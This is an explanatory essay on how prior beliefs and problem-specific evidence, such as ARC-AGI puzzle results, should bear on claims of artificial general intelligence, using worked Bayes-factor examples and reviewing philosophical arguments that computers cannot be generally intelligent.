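# Prior beliefs and problem-specific evidence in the debate over artificial general intelligence

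## What is being weighed against what

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with the breadth of human intelligence, as opposed to one that can only play chess or read X-rays. Over the decades, researchers have built many programs that did something only people could do before, and observers have tended to disagree about what each one meant. Some took the new program as a sign that machines were getting closer to general intelligence. Others concluded that the task had never required general intelligence. The two camps usually agree on what the program did, but they differ in what they believed beforehand and in what they know about the task. Fairly often, they also mean different things by "general intelligence".

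On 11 June 2024, François Chollet, an AI researcher, and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, launched ARC Prize, a contest offering more than a million dollars for programs that could solve the ARC-AGI puzzles, which Chollet had published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few small grids of coloured squares before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In its announcement, ARC Prize (2024) called the puzzles "easy for humans and impossible for modern AI". Children can solve them, but the best program at the time scored 34%.

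The launch set off a dispute on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, over whether a machine solving a problem that only humans had solved is evidence of AGI. One commenter said it is, unless a person holds a strong prior ("computers can't be AGI") or knows that narrow methods solve the problem. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. A narrow method solves one kind of problem but cannot take on others. The answer is good but very compressed. "Computers can't" may stand for several claims, "AGI" has several current meanings, and a strong prior affects the inference differently than knowledge of a narrow method does.

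### What "computers can't" may mean

Someone who says that computers can't be generally intelligent could have any of these in mind:

1. No digital computer can be, whatever program it runs.
2. No trained neural network can be. (A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a huge set of numbers, which training adjusts bit by bit, instead of from rules that a programmer wrote down.)
3. No language model can be. (A language model is a neural network that learned to predict the next word of a text; chatbots run on them.)
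4. This system, the one on the table today, is not.

The claims go from wide to narrow. Each implies all those below it, assuming that today's system is a language model and setting aside neural networks that run on something other than a digital computer. People who accept the first claim usually rely on an a priori argument about what computers can or cannot be. Such an argument does not depend on how any particular system performs, so they do not need to examine today's system. People who accept only the fourth claim take no position on next year's system. The opposite of the first claim is the possibility claim, that some computer could be generally intelligent, and the opposite of the fourth is the system claim, that today's system is generally intelligent.

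Each claim on the list implies the ones below it, so a single result can refute the first without refuting the rest. Suppose the first ARC Prize had gone to a program that used a clever search through possible rules and no neural network, and suppose further testing had convinced everybody that the program was generally intelligent. The first claim would be refuted, but the other three would survive because the winner was neither a neural network nor a language model. People who held those three only because they held the first would now need a new reason.

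ARC Prize's position in 2024 was a version of the third claim. It wrote that more scale "will not enable LLMs [large language models] to learn new skills", and it called for new architectures or algorithms that would let a system learn while taking the test. ARC Prize was pessimistic about one kind of program, but it probably thought some other kind could do the task, since it offered a million dollars for a program that could.

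A second ambiguity is in what the computer supposedly can't do. People slide between solving the puzzles and being generally intelligent, which are different things. In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra took the third version of the test, in which the solver has to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness, the software that decides what a model sees, remembers and may use. After that, nobody can reasonably maintain that no computer can solve puzzles of this sort. The result doesn't refute the claim that no computer can be generally intelligent, since its defenders never said that the puzzles required general intelligence. ARC Prize also still held a weaker version of the fourth claim, that nobody has yet shown this system to be AGI. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from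 a harness, not the model* quotes the organisation as "not claiming that it is AGI", and reports that Knoop wrote that the evidence for calling it AGI was still lacking.

It is less clear how the Astra result affects the 2024 claim about scale. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article from the same month, points out that today's language models can call on other computational modules to fill in their weak spots. A defender of the 2024 claim could therefore say that the result came from new ideas, as predicted, and that a merely bigger language model would have failed. That may be true, but this defense also shows how people can keep making a claim about "language models" after the systems it originally described have been superseded, if the meaning of the phrase changes unnoticed.

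Failures are even weaker evidence for the wider claims. When one language model fails a puzzle, the failure gives the fourth claim some support for that model. Extending the claim to all language models requires an explanation of why the model failed, and extending it to all computers requires an argument that test scores can't supply.

### Three meanings of AGI

Musser reports that OpenAI suggested AGI may have arrived or become imminent with Astra. ARC Prize looked at the same model and declined to agree. Their positions differ partly over the evidence and partly over what "AGI" means.

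For ARC Prize, AGI is a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* takes its formal definition from Chollet's 2019 paper, which defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. "Priors" here means the knowledge a system brings to a task, not the probabilities discussed above. On this view, two programs that play chess equally well can differ enormously in intelligence if one learned from fifty games and the other needed fifty million. Skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence because developers can, in ARC Prize's word, "buy" it with unlimited training data. For the same reason, ARC Prize's puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have at birth or pick up very early with hardly any teaching. The puzzles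 exclude written English because it would favour whoever had read the most.

Someone who defines AGI this way will want to know what a machine was trained on before it was tested. A perfect score means little if the machine practiced on a hundred thousand similar puzzles, so a middling score without such practice might be much better evidence of general intelligence.

The economic definition comes from the charter that OpenAI adopted in 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, it does not matter how a system acquired its skill. Outperforming accountants through memorisation counts in full, while a puzzle score counts only so far as it helps to predict performance at work. ARC Prize accepts the definition as a useful goal but rejects it as a measure of intelligence. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues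 (2025), in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, object that it reduces social and scientific questions to an economic measure. They also criticise ARC, which they fear becomes in practice another leaderboard for laboratories to chase. OpenAI may now rely on the definition less than it did. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as giving AGI less prominence than the charter had.

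The most detailed of the three is the ability profile in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). Its co-authors include Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of large claims for language models, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of the field those models grew out of, so people with quite different expectations could at least agree on this definition. *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make that measurable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard psychological model of human abilities, to derive ten broad abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each is worth ten points out of a hundred. GPT-4, from 2023, scored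 27 and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57, with both scoring zero for storing long-term memories.

Under that scoring scheme, working out an unstated rule from examples is one part of on-the-spot reasoning, alongside planning, deduction and understanding what other people believe. A machine that went from hopeless to perfect on every abstract puzzle would gain less than ten points there, and perhaps a few more for visual processing. If it still could not store new memories, it could score at most 90. Success on ARC-AGI is therefore evidence about a small part of general intelligence under this definition, but about the central part under ARC Prize's definition. Success in the job market would not establish that a machine meets this definition either, because Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are measuring human-level AI and not "economy-level AI".

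Small changes in wording matter too. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick asks whether Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and answers "almost". He acknowledges that his wording leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. If it included them, "almost" would be very hard to defend. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, by contrast, told Musser that AGI came with the first language models, which were barely articulate but could do an open-ended range of things. He treats how clever a system is and how general it is as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. On this view AGI arrived years ago, and a new puzzle result would not change that verdict.

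One response is that the dispute is about words. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, comes close to this view. He writes that three leading definitions, including ARC Prize's and the ability profile, describe three different quantities rather than giving three estimates of the same one. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. The skill-acquisition and psychometric definitions did not, and the result under the economic definition could not be determined without data on how far machines were replacing workers. He did all the scoring himself and says that nobody has yet repeated it independently, so this is an illustration more than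 a finding. He predicts that further evidence about what machines can do will not by itself settle the dispute. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the underlying problem the "illusion of consensus", in which a shared term hides the fact that its users want different things.

They are probably right about the word. But two people can agree on a definition, even just for one conversation, and still disagree about whether Astra's score is evidence that Astra meets it. The Hacker News commenter was describing this second disagreement, and probability theory has a tool for it.

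### Bayes's rule in odds form

Bayes's rule is the arithmetic for revising a probability when new information comes in. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, one chance for and four against. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor, or likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. With H for the claim, E for the evidence and a vertical bar for "given", the same rule looks like this:

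P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The odds form of Bayes' theorem follows from the more familiar form, P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E). Dividing this equation for H by the same equation for not-H cancels P(E), so the posterior odds equal the prior odds times a factor, P(E | H) / P(E | not-H). A factor above 1 makes the claim more probable, a factor below 1 makes it less probable, and a factor of exactly 1 changes nothing. Something is evidence for a claim, in this sense, if its factor is above 1. It need not make the claim likely, let alone prove it, and people arguing online about whether some result "is evidence" often overlook this.

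Suppose Ana wonders whether her neighbour, who travels a lot, is at home. Before looking out, Ana puts the probability at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Then she sees a lamp on in the neighbour's window. When the neighbour is in, the lamp is on at that hour nine times out of ten. When the neighbour is away, it is on one time in ten, because she sometimes forgets to turn it off. The Bayes factor is 0.9 divided by 0.1, which is 9. Multiplying the original odds by 9 gives 9 to 4, so Ana should now think it about 69% likely that her neighbour is in.

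Suppose Ana also knows that the neighbour has put the lamp on a timer that switches it on every evening. The lamp is then just as likely to be on in an empty flat as in an occupied one, so the factor is 1 and Ana stays at 20%. Now suppose there is no timer, but Ana drove her neighbour to the airport that morning and puts the chance that the neighbour is back at one in a thousand. The lamp still multiplies the odds by nine, but Ana ends up at just under 1%.

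Ana remains doubtful in both cases, but for different reasons. The timer corresponds to the commenter's narrow method. It changes the Bayes factor, so the lamp is no longer evidence. The trip to the airport corresponds to the strong prior. The lamp is still as good a piece of evidence as before, but it has to overcome much lower prior odds. If Ana then heard footsteps through the wall, she could multiply her odds after the lamp by the Bayes factor for the footsteps.

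## How a prior and a test result combine

Ana had only two possibilities to weigh, because her neighbour was either in or out. Someone who watches a computer take a test has three:

- No computer can be generally intelligent.
- Some computer can be, but this one is not.
- This one is.

Exactly one of these is true, so their probabilities add up to 1. The system claim is the last item alone. The possibility claim covers the last two items, so its probability is the sum of their probabilities.

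Bayes's rule works much the same way with three possibilities as with two. We multiply the prior of each by the probability of the evidence if that possibility is true, then compare the products. An online tutorial, *Bayes' rule, odds form*, illustrates this with a murder. Reverend Green starts with an 80% chance of being the murderer, Mrs White 8% and Colonel Mustard 4%, with the rest reserved for other explanations. The murderer is then found to have used a wrench, which Green would have done with probability 60%, White 90% and Mustard 30%. Multiplying gives 48 for Green, 7.2 for White and 1.2 for Mustard. Judged by the wrench alone, White would be the main suspect. But Green was ten times as likely as White before the wrench was considered, and he is still nearly seven times as likely afterward.

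### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Ben gives the possibility claim a probability of 0.5. If that claim is true, he gives the system claim a probability of 0.1, so its overall probability is 0.05. That leaves 0.45 for the case in which some computer can be generally intelligent but this one is not. He thinks a generally intelligent system would pass the test with probability 0.9, since even an able test-taker sometimes makes mistakes, and that any other system would pass with probability 0.3. In practice, people have to estimate this last number from what they know about narrow methods for the problem. The computer passes the test.

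| Case | Before | Chance of a pass | Product | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No computer can be generally intelligent | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.45 |
| Some can, but this one is not | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.135 | 0.41 |
| This one is | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.14 |

The products add up to 0.33, the probability Ben should have given a pass before he saw the result. Dividing each product by 0.33 gives the last column. The probability of the system claim has risen from 0.05 to 0.14, and that of the possibility claim from 0.50 to 0.55.

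Now suppose that systems without general intelligence pass this test only one time in a hundred. The products become 0.005, 0.0045 and 0.045, and a pass raises the probability of the system claim to 0.83 and that of the possibility claim to 0.91. Ben still expects generally intelligent systems to pass nine times out of ten, so the change comes entirely from his lower estimate for other systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* similarly describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors.

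Carla agrees with Ben about the test, and also gives the system claim a probability of 0.1 if the possibility claim is true. But she has read an argument that computers cannot be generally intelligent and finds it very convincing, so she gives the possibility claim only 0.001.

| Who | Possibility claim before | Chance that other systems pass | System claim before | System claim after a pass | Possibility claim after a pass |
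|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Carla | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| Carla | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.009 | 0.010 |

Ben's two rows differ only because other systems pass the two tests at different rates, while Ben's results differ from Carla's because their priors differ. The Bayes factor for the system claim is 0.9/0.3 = 3 on the easier test and 0.9/0.01 = 90 on the harder one. Both people should use the same factor for a given test. Kass and Raftery (1995) stress in *Bayes Factors* that it does not depend on the prior. A pass on the harder test raises Carla's probability for the system claim about ninetyfold, but it is still under 1%.

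Ben on the easier test and Carla on the harder one will probably both say they are not convinced, but different things would change their minds. Showing Ben that narrow methods almost never pass would raise his probability from 0.14 to 0.83. The same demonstration would raise Carla's only from 0.0003 to 0.009. A single pass would bring her to even odds on the system claim only if the Bayes factor were 9,999, which means that systems without general intelligence would pass about once in 11,000 attempts. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure about a puzzle test, especially since the test may have faults. Someone who wants to persuade Carla would probably do better to address the argument she read.

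A test result also changes the probability of the possibility claim less than that of the system claim, because the possibility claim covers more than one case. If some computer can be generally intelligent, this one may be, but most likely isn't. Kass and Raftery explain that the probability of the data under such a claim is an average over the cases it covers, weighted by how likely each one is. On the easier test, Ben's average is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.36, against 0.3 if no computer can be generally intelligent, so the Bayes factor for the possibility claim is only 1.2. On the harder test it is 9.9.

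Ben assumes that a computer without general intelligence is equally likely to pass whether or not any computer could have it. Someone else might disagree and see a pass as a sign that the field is heading toward general intelligence, even if this computer doesn't have it. That person might put the chance of a pass at 0.1 if no computer can have general intelligence, and keep 0.3 for a computer that lacks it if others can have it. A pass would then raise the possibility claim from 0.50 to 0.78, but the system claim only to 0.20. So this assumption matters a lot, even if two people agree on every other number. Whoever prefers 0.1 needs a reason, beyond the score itself, to expect narrow methods to do worse at these puzzles if AGI is impossible.

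### What a failure changes

Suppose instead that the computer fails Ben's easier test. A generally intelligent system fails it with probability 0.1 and anything else with probability 0.7, so the three products are 0.35, 0.315 and 0.005. The probability of the system claim falls by a factor of about seven, from 0.05 to 0.007, while that of the possibility claim barely changes, from 0.50 to 0.48.

Of the 0.5 probability that Ben gave the possibility claim, 0.05 came from the chance that this computer is generally intelligent. The other 0.45 came from the chance that this computer is not but another could be, perhaps one that nobody has built yet. This computer's failure is not evidence against other computers, so even if it proved that this one is not generally intelligent, the probability of the possibility claim would fall only to 0.47. If a pass proved the system claim, that probability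 would rise to 1, because one generally intelligent computer is enough to show that there can be one. On the harder test, where a pass is good evidence but not proof, it rises to 0.91 after a pass and falls to 0.48 after a failure.

A similar asymmetry arises with fossils. Nunley's *Fossils, Fishnets, Fine-tuning…and Flaws in Elliott Sober's Defense of Common Ancestry* discusses the philosopher Elliott Sober's argument that finding an intermediate fossil supports common ancestry far more than persisting gaps in the record count against it. Nunley accepts common ancestry but thinks the argument is deeply flawed, partly because it does not address the most serious challenge from the fossil record, which bears particularly on gradualist versions of the theory. A version of this worry applies to computers. The asymmetry protects a broad claim like "some computer could be generally intelligent",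 which doesn't predict that any particular machine will succeed. But the claim that the next, larger language model will pass is a definite prediction, and a failure can count heavily against it.

For the system claim, a failure can even be stronger evidence than a pass. On Ben's easier test, a pass multiplies the odds by 3, while a failure divides them by 7. This is typical of tests that many narrow methods pass. Most adults can learn to play passable chess, so a computer that can't learn it is a poor candidate for AGI, but one that plays well may be just a chess program.

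Despite the asymmetry, anyone who counts passes as evidence must also count failures. The prior has to equal the average of the probabilities held after a pass and after a failure, each weighted by how likely that result was beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) lists this rule among the direct consequences of the definition of conditional probability. Ben expected a pass with probability 0.33 and a failure with probability 0.67, and 0.33 × 0.14 + 0.67 × 0.007 equals his prior of 0.05, apart from rounding. If a pass would have raised his probability, a failure must lower it at least a little.

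### When many failures count

Several failed tests can greatly lower the probability of the possibility claim, even if each lowers it only slightly. Suppose that ten computers fail Ben's easier test, that each had the same 0.1 chance of being generally intelligent if any computer can be, and that they work in unrelated ways, so one computer's result is no guide to another's. Each failure multiplies the odds on the possibility claim by about 0.91, and ten failures lower its probability from 0.50 to 0.29. But if the ten are copies of one program and always give the same answers, the last nine failures add no evidence, and the probability stays at 0.48, where the first failure left it. Real systems are somewhere in between, since engineers borrow each other's ideas and often build on the same models.

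The effect of an unsuccessful search on the possibility claim depends on how much of the space of methods it has covered. Suppose each way of building a computer program is weighted by how likely it was to be the one that worked if any could, and that researchers would have recognised a generally intelligent program if they had built one. If they have covered a share c of that weighted space and found nothing, the odds on the possibility claim shrink by a factor of 1 − c. Starting from a probability of 0.5, covering a tenth of the space lowers it to 0.47, covering half lowers it to 0.33, and covering nine tenths lowers it to 0.09. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so a million attempts in one small part of the space can lower the odds less than a dozen spread widely.

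In the Hacker News dispute, a commenter who defended the claim that "absence of evidence is evidence of absence" rightly added that it depends on how well the search covered the space. Someone who has looked in every drawer of a desk for a passport has good evidence that it isn't there, but looking in the top drawer fifty times provides about as much evidence as looking once.

The contests on the ARC-AGI puzzles show how hard it is to estimate c. ARC Prize (2025) reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries in 2025, and that the Grand Prize remained unclaimed. The best entry scored 24% on the second version of the puzzles, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. These failures are very weak evidence that no computer can be generally intelligent, because the teams were trying to win a puzzle contest, mostly with whatever was cheap and available, and many of the entries were probably revisions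 of one another. They are rather stronger evidence that the puzzles are hard to solve with the narrow methods people had thought of by then. That lowers the chance that other systems pass, and so makes a later pass more impressive.

One participant in the 2024 dispute, who had argued on Bayesian grounds, conceded that nobody knows how large the space is, so the calculation reflects a person's priors more than reality. The participant also suggested that the space might be smaller than it looks, because natural selection, which produced human intelligence, is an optimisation process, and engineers now have general-purpose optimisers in neural network training. The concession seems fair for the possibility claim, where any value of c is close to a guess. It weakens the system claim less, because people can estimate c by running other programs on the same test and counting how many pass.

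### Two objections to calling it evidence

Some people on Hacker News objected to the whole approach. One pointed out that an AGI can add one and one, but nobody would use that as a test for AGI. The fact that an AGI could do something doesn't mean that whatever does it is an AGI.

As a point of logic this is correct, and anyone who claims that a pass proves general intelligence has made this mistake. But evidence can support a hypothesis without proving it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a hypothesis guarantees an observation, then making the observation raises the probability of the hypothesis for anyone who was not already certain about either. The new probability is the old one divided by the probability of the observation, and dividing by a number below 1 makes it larger. Suppose a generally intelligent system were certain to pass Ben's easier test. He would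 expect a pass with probability 0.335, and seeing one would raise the probability of the system claim from 0.05 to 0.15. If the test were adding one and one instead, and 999 out of 1,000 unintelligent programs could do it, a pass would leave the probability at 0.050 to three decimal places. The sum is a useless test because nearly every program passes it, and Bayes's rule accounts for this without any special provision.

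The objection does expose a weakness in the word "could". The evidence depends on how likely a generally intelligent system *would* be to do the thing, compared with other systems. Suppose something hidden behind a screen multiplies ten-digit numbers for an hour without a mistake. A patient person with enough paper could do that, but would be much more likely than a calculator to slip up. The flawless hour is therefore evidence that a calculator is behind the screen.

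The other objection was about language. This critic argued that when people call one thing evidence of another, they mean strong evidence. Nobody calls rain evidence of aliens and then explains that the evidence is extremely weak. On this view, if every tiny increase in probability counts as evidence, the word no longer means anything.

Rain is a poor example, because it is presumably just as likely with aliens around as without them and so, like the lamp on the timer, is no evidence at all. But the critic is right that "evidence" has two uses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* distinguishes them with a drug test example. Joe is picked at random from a population in which 3% use heroin. The test correctly identifies 95% of users and 90% of non-users, and Joe tests positive. The result is strong incremental evidence that he uses heroin, because it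 raises the probability from 3% to 22.7%. The total evidence is still weak, because he probably doesn't. Confusing the two is the base-rate fallacy. If one person calls a pass evidence of AGI and another replies that the machine obviously isn't AGI, the first may mean incremental evidence and the second total evidence, and both could be right.

Reporting the Bayes factor answers most of the critic's complaint. Kass and Raftery, adapting an older scale by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, call a factor between 1 and 3 "not worth more than a bare mention", 3 to 20 positive, 20 to 150 strong and anything higher very strong. By this standard, a pass on Ben's easier test, with a factor of 1.2, is hardly worth mentioning as evidence that computers can be generally intelligent, and the critic could justifiably complain if anyone made it a headline. For the system claim, the same pass is on the border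 of positive evidence, and a pass on the harder test is strong evidence. These labels are rough, and Kass and Raftery say that the interpretation may depend on the context. They cite an argument that forensic evidence alone should be enough to convict only if it leaves the odds of guilt at 1,000 to 1 or more.

Some statisticians would go further and define evidence without priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view of the biostatistician Richard Royall, who holds that evidence only supports one hypothesis over another, and that the ratio of their likelihoods measures how strongly. He prefers likelihoods because they are better known and more objective than priors. This works well for a drug test with a known error rate, but less well for the possibility claim, because its factor of 1.2 depends on Ben's personal judgement that this computer has a 0.1 chance of being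 generally intelligent if any can be. If he had said 0.5, the factor would have been 2.

How far evidence moves someone can be measured by the change in probability or by the change in odds. A pass on the easier test adds about 0.09 to Ben's probability for the system claim and only 0.0002 to Carla's, but it triples the odds for both. Philosophers disagree about which measure should count as evidential support. Carla can truthfully say that the result hardly moved her, but that gives her no reason to tell Ben that it shouldn't have moved him.

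## Arguments that computers can or cannot be generally intelligent

Carla gave the possibility claim one chance in a thousand because she had read an argument that computers cannot be generally intelligent. People who make such arguments deny different things. Some expect that a computer's behaviour will always fall short of people's in some respect, while the philosopher John Searle accepted that a computer could behave perfectly but denied that it would understand anything. How Carla should respond to a test result depends on which argument convinced her.

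### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic, a sentence that in effect means "this system does not prove this sentence". If the system proved the sentence, the sentence would be false, and the system could also prove that it was false, because checking a proof is mechanical and can be expressed in arithmetic. The system would then contradict itself. So a consistent system does not prove the sentence, and the sentence is therefore true.

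The philosopher J. R. Lucas applied Gödel's incompleteness theorem to computers in "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961). A computer with a fixed program follows rules mechanically, so the statements it can assert as true are the theorems of some formal system. If the computer is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce, but Lucas argued that a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true. He concluded that the human mind is not equivalent to that computer or to any other, since the same reasoning works for every computer. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate, and he hoped to find it in a future theory uniting quantum mechanics with gravity.

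The philosopher Hilary Putnam had published the best-known reply a year before Lucas's paper. The person can prove only that if the machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the machine can prove that too. To go further, the person has to know that the machine is consistent, and a program that could match a human mathematician would probably be far too complicated for anyone to know that. People also have a poor record of judging consistency. Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on axioms that he took for laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him of a contradiction in them. Lucas answered that people who find a contradiction in their beliefs go back and correct something, so they are fallible without being inconsistent in the damaging sense. But a programmer could build a machine that does the same.

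C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everybody except Lucas can assert it without contradicting themselves, and nobody would take this as a sign that Lucas lacked general intelligence. Most logicians who have written about Lucas's argument reject it.

Even if Lucas was right, his conclusion rules out very little that anyone could observe. Each machine has a Gödel sentence it can't prove, but a second machine with that sentence as an extra axiom can prove it at once. His argument doesn't identify any theorem that people can prove and no machine can, so no list of proved theorems could refute him. He accepted that a machine might outdo people in nearly every respect and still have this one weakness. Such a machine would easily qualify as AGI under the economic definition and would lose almost no points under the ability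 profile. Lucas added that if engineers built a machine so complex that his argument failed for it, he would call it a mind and no longer a machine.

Penrose held that computers cannot even imitate all the outward effects of human understanding, so a long enough interrogation should reveal that any computer lacks it. A computer that passed every such interrogation would be evidence against his view.

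### Searle's Chinese room

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), Searle imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass in slips of paper written in Chinese, which he can't read. He uses a rulebook in English to choose which symbols to pass back, based only on the shapes of the symbols he receives. The rulebook is so good that the people outside take his answers for those of a native speaker. Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. He thinks understanding also requires something that brains have because of their physical and chemical powers.

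According to the systems reply, the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, even though Searle does not. He is only one part of the system, as a neuron is only one part of a brain, and no single neuron understands English. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two systems, one of which understands Chinese but cannot tell the other so in English.

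The rulebook in the Chinese room argument would probably require so many steps for each answer that a man following it could not finish a single reply in his lifetime. Intuitions about a man with a book may therefore be a poor guide to a process of that size. The argument remains unresolved, and people who find it obviously right and people who find it hopeless seem to start from different ideas of what understanding is.

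Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that the machine behaves perfectly, so no observation could settle whether it understands. If Searle is right, a flawless conversation is equally likely with or without understanding. It therefore has a Bayes factor of 1 for the claim that the machine understands, and making the test harder would not change that.

Whether Searle's argument bears on AGI depends on the definition. ARC Prize's definition, OpenAI's and the ability profile do not require understanding in his sense, so Carla could accept everything he wrote and still give the possibility claim a probability of 0.99 under any of the three. If she thinks that a generally intelligent thing has to understand what it says, she has a reason to deny that any program could make a computer generally intelligent. But Searle also thought that brains are machines and that a different machine with the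 same powers could think, though not merely because it ran the right program.

### Skill that nobody can write down as rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued against the AI research of his day in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most researchers at the time tried to write down human knowledge as facts and rules that a computer could reason from. Dreyfus thought this approach misdescribed skill. A learner driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, while an experienced driver changes gear when it feels right. An expert who is asked for the rules can only recite the ones that beginners use.

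Dreyfus also argued that relying on rules leads to a regress. To apply a rule, someone has to recognise that it applies to the present situation. If a second rule governs that recognition, someone has to know when to apply the second rule, and so on. He thought people escape the regress because they are always already in a situation. Their bodies, needs and upbringing make a few things stand out as relevant before any reasoning starts. A computer with a long list of facts would first have to work out which of them mattered.

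The mathematician Alan Turing had answered an argument of this type in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). He distinguished rules of conduct, such as "stop at red lights", which people know and follow, from laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak", which describe what people's bodies do whether they know it or not. Even if nobody can write a complete book of conduct, human behaviour may still obey laws, and a computer could in principle calculate what follows from them. Dreyfus agreed that simulating the physics of a brain was different from writing down what people know, but he doubted that such a simulation was practical.

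The first part of Dreyfus's argument doesn't apply to neural networks, since their designers don't write the rules down. He acknowledged this in the 1992 edition of his book, renamed *What Computers Still Can't Do*, but raised another doubt. A network has to generalise from its examples to new cases, and he thought it would do so as people do only if it had a body and needs enough like theirs to find the same things similar.

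Dreyfus's original argument is therefore narrower than the title of his book. It applies only to programs whose knowledge people have written down as rules, so it is not one of the four claims that "computers can't" may stand for. A hand-written program with ordinary common sense would refute it. A successful neural network would not, and might suggest that he was right about rules. The later doubt is easier to test. Language models have no bodies but often pick out what matters in an unfamiliar conversation, which is evidence against that doubt, at least for tasks that people do with words.

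### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* came out in 2022, with a second edition in 2025. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review of the first edition by a colleague of Smith's, reconstructs the argument in roughly these steps:

1. To build a machine with human-level intelligence, engineers would have to emulate the human brain in software.
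2. To emulate a system, they need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. The brain is a complex system.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. AGI is therefore impossible.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Landgrebe and Smith describe complex systems as ones that nobody can average over without losing information, and whose behaviour depends on more than the last step or two. A die is simple by this standard, because a few thousand throws show all there is to know about the next one. A conversation is complex because what someone means by "fine, then" may depend on a quarrel an hour ago, and any collection of earlier conversations may lack one quite like it. Landgrebe and Smith infer that language has no stable pattern from which engineers could draw adequate training data, and they compare building an AGI to building a perpetual motion machine.

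Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith use "cannot" to mean both that nobody now knows a method for modelling complex systems and that no method could exist. They need to show the second, but their evidence supports the first. They concede that mathematicians will discover new kinds of model, but say that the advance would have to be more far-reaching than the calculus and that two leading scientists, Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, have ruled it out. Rapaport replies that nobody before Newton and Leibniz could have foreseen the calculus either. He also points out that Landgrebe and Smith come close to making the fourth step true by definition, since they describe complex systems as those that cannot be usefully predicted. A textbook they cite on complex systems takes the opposite view and calls such systems algorithmic.

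Rapaport also objects that AGI doesn't need a perfect model. Human drivers have accidents, people miss puns, and in an emergency they sometimes say the wrong thing. If a machine only has to be as good as people, it can make mistakes too. A balloonist doesn't track the atoms of gas in the balloon, and would fly worse if they tried. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that the only way to get to the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder can be long enough.

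He is right that Landgrebe and Smith have no proof, but that may be too much to ask for. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it conflicts with well-tested laws, and nobody requires them to show that the idea is also self-contradictory. Landgrebe and Smith could reasonably rest their case on a law of that kind, but they seem to have instead a long record of failed attempts to model complex systems exactly, which is the same sort of evidence as an unsuccessful search.

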